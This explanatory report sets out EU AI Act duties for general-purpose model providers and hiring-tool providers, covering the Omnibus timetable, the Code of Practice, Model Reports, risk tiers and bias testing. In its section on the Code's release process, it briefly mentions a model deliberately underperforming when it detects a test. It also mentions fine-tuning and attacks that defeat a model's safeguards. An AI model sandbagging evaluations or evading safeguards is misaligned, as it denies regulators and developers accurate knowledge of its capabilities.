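# Complying with the EU AI Act: what certificates, audits and conformity evidence can and cannot show

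## What does the AI Act ask, of whom, and from when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last main one due on 2 August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring and credit, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and puts separate duties on the companies that train large general-purpose models. Most AI software has no obligations under the Act. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the share at 85%, an estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal.

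### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A second company builds a hiring tool on that model, adding a screen for recruiters, a link to the applicant database, and instructions that make the model score each CV against a job description. An employer then buys the tool. The Act treats these three businesses differently, based on a few definitions in *Article 3*, which the European Commission has published online.

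The first company sells a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into many different products. A model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The hiring tool is therefore an AI system, which the Act describes as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

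A provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. The model company provides a model and the tool company provides a system, so both are providers. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. These roles depend on what an organisation does, so an employer that commissions its own hiring tool and runs it under its own name becomes a provider too. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

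The tool company is responsible for the finished product but did not train the model that the product mainly relies on. The Act therefore requires it to sign a written agreement with its supplier that sets out the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply.

### Five classes of duty

The prohibitions apply to everyone. They cover, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring and systems that detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 they also cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This newer ban is unusual for the Act because it depends so directly on a system's output. A provider breaks it if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks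 reasonable safeguards against them.

The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a system can fall into this class in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight sensitive areas, such as ranking job applicants. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must have a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and write instructions for deployers. A provider may treat a system in an Annex III area as exempt from the high-risk class if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database.

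Transparency duties are lighter. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, deployers must label deepfakes, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. One product can fall into several classes at once. For example, a hiring tool that interviews candidates by chat must meet both the transparency duties and those for high-risk systems.

The two remaining classes concern models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence,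 harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for model providers to show that they comply.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

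The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for products already on the market, the consolidated Article 111, which the website Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

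| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original prohibitions, a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against model providers; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
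| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Model providers thus had duties under the Act for a year before anyone could fine them for neglecting those duties. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements will not apply to providers of hiring tools for another year.

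Some of those tools may never have to meet the requirements. Article 111, as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit's reprint of the official text, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before that date can keep selling that type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be lawfully on sale in 2029 without ever having met the high-risk requirements. Only a tool intended for public authorities would face the 2030 deadline.

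### Why the dates moved, and who objected

In the preamble, Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, justify the delay by noting that the technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking conformity were all late. They also argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs out of proportion to any benefit. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the press release on the final vote, adds competitiveness and legal certainty as reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline for high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

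The Commission first proposed that the Annex III requirements begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards became available. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates, and so did Parliament and the Council. The requirements will therefore start on 2 December 2027, even if some standards are still missing.

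Critics objected to the delay and to the way it came about. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis with eight other organisations, points out that employers, police forces and public services already use such systems, so people harmed by them will wait longer for the Act's protections. The organisations wanted the Commission to supply the missing guidance and standards and leave the law unchanged. They also complain that the evidence was weak and that there was no proper impact assessment. Niestadt supports the last point, reporting that the Commission made no separate assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

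*AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), raises a more specific worry, that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before December 2027 to benefit from the exemption for older designs. There is no evidence yet that they are doing so, but they have a clear incentive. The original Act already had such an exemption, with a cut-off in August 2026. The Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the other deadlines, which extended the exemption to sixteen more months of product launches. Nobody in this dispute denies that the standards were late, and that is a fair reason to give providers more time, but a much weaker one for indefinitely exempting whatever they launch in the meantime from the requirements.

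The Commission wanted to drop the registration of systems that providers themselves declare not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept it, as the critics wanted, but the public entry will no longer contain the provider's justification.

### Fines and supervisors

A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The higher of the two figures normally applies. Since the Omnibus, the lower figure applies to small mid-caps for breaches other than prohibited practices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes small mid-caps as companies that are too large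 for the usual small-business rules but have fewer than 750 employees. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements.

Who supervises a product depends partly on who made the model inside it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also been the sole supervisor of most systems that run on a model from the same company or group, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everything else, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. So the independent hiring-tool company answers to a national authority, but the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool made by the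 model company itself. An employer who bought either tool would still be under national supervision.

The AI Office had only 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has pressed for active enforcement, argued that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Office does, most companies will seldom hear from it, and their customers will have to rely largely on documents that the companies produce or pay for.

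### Four claims that are easy to confuse

An employer comparing hiring tools might read on a vendor's website that the product complies with the AI Act, that the company holds a certificate, that an auditor found no bias, and that the tool is trustworthy. These can be four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

How much a buyer can learn from a statement that the provider has met its legal duties depends on which duties apply at the time. In December 2026 the maker of a hiring tool can be fully compliant without any risk management system, because that requirement will not yet apply. From December 2027 a buyer will be able to learn more from the same statement about a new tool, but no more than today about an exempt older one.

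Another claim is that the provider has sound procedures, meaning that it has written down how it designs, tests and monitors its products, and that its staff follow those rules. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will notice a fault, but they do not guarantee a good product, and a careless firm may still happen to ship a good one.

A provider may also claim that the system passed certain tests. Such a claim covers only one version of the system, tested on one set of data at a past date. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a tool accurately scored English CVs for accounting posts in March, that result does not show whether it ranks Portuguese nurses fairly after an update in June.

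The employer and the applicants care mostly about a fourth claim, that the system will behave acceptably in use. This is a prediction about applicants nobody has seen yet and recruiters who may ignore the instructions. The Act makes some provision in case the prediction is wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, can require a new conformity assessment.

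Once the high-risk requirements apply, a provider can meet them only by having a quality management system and testing its AI system. Evidence of compliance will therefore also be some evidence about the provider's procedures and test results, and weaker evidence about how the system behaves. But good procedures, test results or behaviour do not establish compliance. For example, a tool that treats every applicant fairly is still unlawful if its provider never drew up the technical documentation.

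Industry terms blur these distinctions, and the Act does little to clarify them. The European Commission's copy of Article 3 contains 68 definitions, but none for certification, audit, assurance or trustworthiness. Certification ordinarily means a third party's written statement that an organisation, process or product meets a stated standard. The claim it supports depends on that standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, concerns procedures, while one from a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess high-risk systems) concerns legal requirements.

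An audit is an examination against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. It most often covers procedures and their records, but a "bias audit" usually tests the system's outputs. Assurance is the broadest of these terms and covers any evidence and argument meant to justify confidence in a claim. It can refer to any of the four, so a buyer has to ask what the assurance is about.

"Trustworthy" is the term most easily misread. The European Commission ties it to legal compliance, writing in its answers to common questions that high-risk systems must meet certain requirements "to make sure they are safe and trustworthy". Most readers will take it as a promise about how a system behaves. The CE marking is easily misread in the same way. By putting it on an AI system, the provider indicates that the product conforms to the Act's requirements and to any other EU law that calls for the marking.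 For many Annex III systems, no outside body will have checked whether that is true.

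## What must the provider of a general-purpose model write down and do?

The company that trained the model inside the hiring tool has had its own duties since August 2025, and most of them require it to write documentation for others. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the standard duties, and Article 55 adds heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

### Four documents and their readers

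The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* include the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy used. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but does not file it anywhere. The AI Office can request it for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, so more than a year could pass before anyone outside the provider reads its documentation.

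The model company must give the maker of the hiring tool information about the model without being asked, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture and number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), as well as the type and origin of the training data. It does not include test results. Article 53 also requires that the information give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider that supplies only the listed items may still fail to comply. But nothing guarantees the tool company test scores, let alone scores for ranking job applicants, so it has to negotiate for them or run its own tests.

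The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all models. It comes with a Model Documentation Form on which a provider can record the information it must provide to both groups of readers. The sample entries below describe an invented language model, and the last two columns follow the Act's rules on who may see which information.

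| Item | Sample entry | Companies building on the model | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks | Drafting, summarising and sorting text in office software | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | No covert surveillance, no malware | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out; up to 150,000 words at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Public web pages and licensed news archives, with duplicates removed | Yes | Yes |
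| Training compute | 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations | Not required | Yes |
| Energy used in training | 50,000 megawatt-hours | Not required | Yes |

EU law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has reserved that use, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. A provider's copyright policy must commit it to detecting and respecting these reservations with state-of-the-art technology. One policy can cover all of a company's models, and Article 53 does not require the company to publish it. The policy is evidence of a procedure, but it does not show whether the software that collected the training data complied with the notices.

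Only one of the four documents, the training summary, has to be public. It must follow a template from the AI Office, which came out on 24 July 2025 according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, an overview by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 need not retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify each such gap.

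Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the model's parameters are public and the licence lets anybody use, change and redistribute the model. Licences that are limited to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users do not qualify. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because, as the European Commission points out, publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind them.

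### How much computing brings a model under the rules

A company first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The legal definition depends on what a model can do, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training compute as a stand-in. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

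The threshold for presumed systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the duty can arise before training starts. The provider does the counting. It must include compute spent on generating private synthetic training data, even data it later discards. If it trains a small model to imitate a larger one, it does not count the compute that went into the larger one. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have used slightly more than 10^25.

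A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example because newer models are far more capable. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

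What if the hiring-tool company fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further on its own data? Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the invented model in the table, that would be 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and the company trains it on 300,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

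6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) = 9 × 10^20 operations

This is less than a twenty-thousandth of the threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels. A company that reaches them only has to document its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also meet Article 55.

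The amount of compute used in training is a poor guide to what the training changed. The Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and an attacker may not need much of it. The guidelines name a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the underlying test, so a dangerous modification that uses little compute could in principle make somebody a provider. However, the Commission's answers to common questions mention only the one-third rule, and most companies will probably read only those answers.

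### From the framework to the release decision

*Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article gives no method for doing these things. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies one in its Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted and which contains ten commitments. Its steps are easiest to follow through the example of a company whose next model has become very good at finding flaws in software.

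The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The framework sets out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and who is responsible for what. It also states when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

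Next, the company identifies the risks its model poses. It must always consider the four kinds of large-scale harm mentioned earlier, including cyber offence (enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks). It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which of them are systemic. Discrimination appears only as an example of these other risks, so a company can follow the chapter faithfully and still learn very little about how its model ranks job applicants.

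For each risk, the company writes scenarios. In one, a small criminal group with little expertise might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it. The company then collects evidence on how likely and how harmful this would be. Some of the evidence doesn't involve the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts. The rest comes from evaluations, in which testers might plant flaws in a copy of the hospital software and count how many the model can find and exploit.

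These tests are of little use if they understate what the model can do, so the testers must use tools and fine-tuning at least as good as those the criminals in the scenario could use. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. In most cases, qualified outside evaluators must test the model too. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a label such as "moderate".

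The release decision depends on the risk tiers the company sets. For cyber offence, it must define tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A lower tier might be exploiting known flaws in small programs, and a higher one carrying out an entire attack on a well-defended network without expert help. The company must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed an ability and attackers may later get around its safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

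The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Two companies with identical test results could draw the line in different places, so that one releases its model and the other does not, and both would be following the Code. This freedom is defensible. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and any limit they had written into the Code in 2025 would have been a guess about models that did not yet exist. But it also means that the company with the most to gain from a release sets the standard for allowing it. With no limit in the Code to point to, a regulator who disagrees must show that the company's reasoning is inadequate.

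The company makes several smaller judgements of this kind, such as how wide the safety margin should be. It can also conclude that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, if benchmark scores are no higher and nothing else suggests more risk. It then doesn't have to commission outside evaluations of the new model or publish a summary of its report, but it must justify the conclusion to the AI Office.

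### Safeguards, reports and incidents

To make the cyber risk acceptable, the company might train the model to refuse requests for attack code, monitor what users type, or at first give access only to vetted security professionals. Whatever it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. The company must also protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without these safeguards. At a minimum, its security must aim to stop insiders and a criminal team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

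The company submits a Model Report to the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored. For the hospital scenario, they could see whether the model found the flaw unaided or only after many hints. They can also ask for more samples.

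The AI Office receives this report but does not license the model. The company must send it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and already has an interim version. The Office gets the full text, except for anything that national security law requires the company to withhold. Everybody else gets at most a summary, which signatories must publish only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and which can leave out sensitive commercial information. A hiring-tool company may therefore find only a few paragraphs, or nothing, on its supplier's website about why the supplier considers the model safe.

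The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for this work. One way to meet the commitment is to put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risks, and to have a separate person assure the board that the process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities. It appeared in October 2026, nearly three months after enforcement began.

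After release, a company must update the Model Report whenever it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or because the model has gained access to new tools. If the company makes a change that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For each of its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. The company must also review its framework at least once a year and record any failures to follow it. These rules make a Model Report more useful than a one-off test result.

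If criminals did use the model to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a hospital network, the company would have to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Further reports are due every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. A company that monitors its model poorly will learn of fewer incidents and so have less to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

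### What signing the Code does in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* says that the Code itself creates no binding obligations. Those come from Articles 53 and 55 and apply whether or not a company has signed. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

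Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to spell out a legal requirement. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A provider that follows the Code gets no such presumption. Samwald and colleagues write at the start of their chapter that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could find that a provider had kept every commitment and still broken Article 55. The Act treats codes as a stopgap until a harmonised standard for these duties appears.

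Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The European Commission will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. It also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but only for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

A provider that has not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that such providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models. So regulators are likely to use the Code to judge even the providers that rejected it.

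### Who has signed, and what their frameworks promise

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and so must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. That makes 22 names, so at least four of the original signatories must have dropped off the list. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not listed, and neither was the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

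Outsiders have little evidence of how fully companies keep the commitments they make by signing the Code, because the Model Reports that would show this go to the AI Office. Companies do describe their own efforts. Shortly before enforcement began, for example, OpenAI outlined how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A customer can learn from such an account which procedures the company says it has, but not whether its staff follow them.

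Outsiders can at least read the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better by adopting each other's best practices.

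The researchers scored what companies had written, not what they did, and used their own criteria, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Code. They also finished before the Commission could fine anybody. A company with a vague framework may run careful tests, and the reverse is equally possible. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study's detail on what was missing is more useful. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" to put off deciding whether to take major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

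The Code is stricter than the frameworks were on several of these points. It requires a changelog that explains every revision, which should make it harder to weaken a commitment without the AI Office noticing. It also expects larger signatories to have an internal audit function or equivalent. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remained limited, partly because little information was public and there were no standardised external audits.

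The Code has less effect on how much risk a company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% in this area, often because they relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Signatories must now define measurable tiers, which should make their language more precise but won't necessarily make their limits stricter. A company can replace "severe" with an exact test score and set that score as high as it thinks it can justify to the AI Office.

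## What must the provider of a high-risk business system prepare?

From 2 December 2027, the firm that sells the hiring tool must show that any new tool it sells meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, no matter how little its supplier tells it about the underlying model. Suppose the tool gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants, with a score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason for each, and the model runs on the model company's servers.

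### Is the tool high-risk?

Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a ranking tool among their examples. The tool counts as high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to their decisions.

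The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The delay makes little difference to this tool, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists CV-sorting software as high-risk.

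Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
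- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The ranking tool profiles every applicant, so the firm cannot exempt it by describing the scores as mere preparation for the recruiter. The draft guidelines classify other hiring software as follows.

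| What the software does | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk | The scores influence who gets an interview |
| Searches online profiles and draws up a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Proposes interview times | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
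| Extracts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | No material effect on selection |
| Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Exempt | It detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

Some of these distinctions are small. A recruiter who searches for nurses with five years' experience could get much the same list of names from an exempt CV database as from a high-risk sourcing tool. The draft is clearer about products with several parts. If the firm splits its tool into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler that together influence who gets the job, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system.

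A firm that sold only the interview scheduler would apply the exemption to itself. It would have to document the scheduler's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets, and why it does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for this assessment at any time and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. The Commission encourages employers to look up exempt systems in the EU database. Since the entry no longer gives the provider's reasons, a careful employer will have to ask the vendor for them.

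Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. According to the European Commission, a system is still high-risk if the provider's examples or sales material promote high-risk uses, even if the terms of service exclude them.

### The technical file and the risks it must cover

The tool must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the firm must set out the evidence for this in the technical documentation required by Article 11. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the tool's purpose and versions, its use of the supplier's model, its data, the main design choices and trade-offs, known limitations, and dated and signed test reports. The firm must complete the documentation before it sells the tool, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. The documentation is for authorities and, where one is involved, a notified body,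 and employers have no general right to see it.

Many of the things the firm documents are its own decisions. For example, it might prefer a tool that finds nearly every qualified nurse over one that keeps the shortlist short. Annex IV requires the firm to explain such a trade-off but does not specify which option to choose.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The firm starts by listing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might mark down people with career breaks, which would hurt many mothers, or a recruiter might reject everybody who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. The firm then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is and reduces the risk by changing the design where it can. It might remove employment dates before the model processes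 the CV and show broad bands instead of exact scores. It then provides warnings and training for recruiters. Finally, the firm must judge the remaining risk acceptable and record why.

The firm must test the tool against metrics and thresholds that the firm set in advance, but the Act does not specify any numbers. The planned European standard would not specify them either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft by the two European standards organisations, requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The maker of a hiring tool therefore has much the same freedom as the model company has under the Code of Practice.

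An invented test shows how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and experienced recruiters consider 200 of the men and 150 of the women qualified. The tool shortlists 200 men, of whom 160 are qualified, and 150 women, of whom 120 are qualified.

- Qualified applicants found: 160/200 = 80% of the men and 120/150 = 80% of the women
- All applicants shortlisted: 200/1,000 = 20% of the men and 150/1,000 = 15% of the women

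The tool treats the sexes equally by the first measure and unequally by the second. The first measure also depends on the recruiters having judged correctly, which would be a poor assumption if they favoured men. A firm could defend using either measure, so an employer learns little from a statement that the tool "passed its bias test" unless it also gives the metric and the threshold.

### Data, accuracy and attacks

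Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm documents where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what gaps remain, and what it did to find and correct bias. It also has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for its market, since a thousand applications for office jobs in Dublin would be weak evidence about warehouse jobs in Naples.

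Since the firm trained nothing itself, the data it controls are mainly its test applications. Article 10 does not make clear how far the firm is also responsible for the text on which the model company trained the model. The firm cannot inspect that text, and handling its own data carefully does not make up for this.

Testing for bias also raises a privacy problem. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities, the firm needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows its use where strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The firm must limit access to the data, not share it, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The ban on sharing is awkward for a company that rents its model. It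 can keep a list of applicants' ethnicities on its own computers, but the tool normally sends CVs to the model company, and a CV that mentions a disability is itself sensitive.

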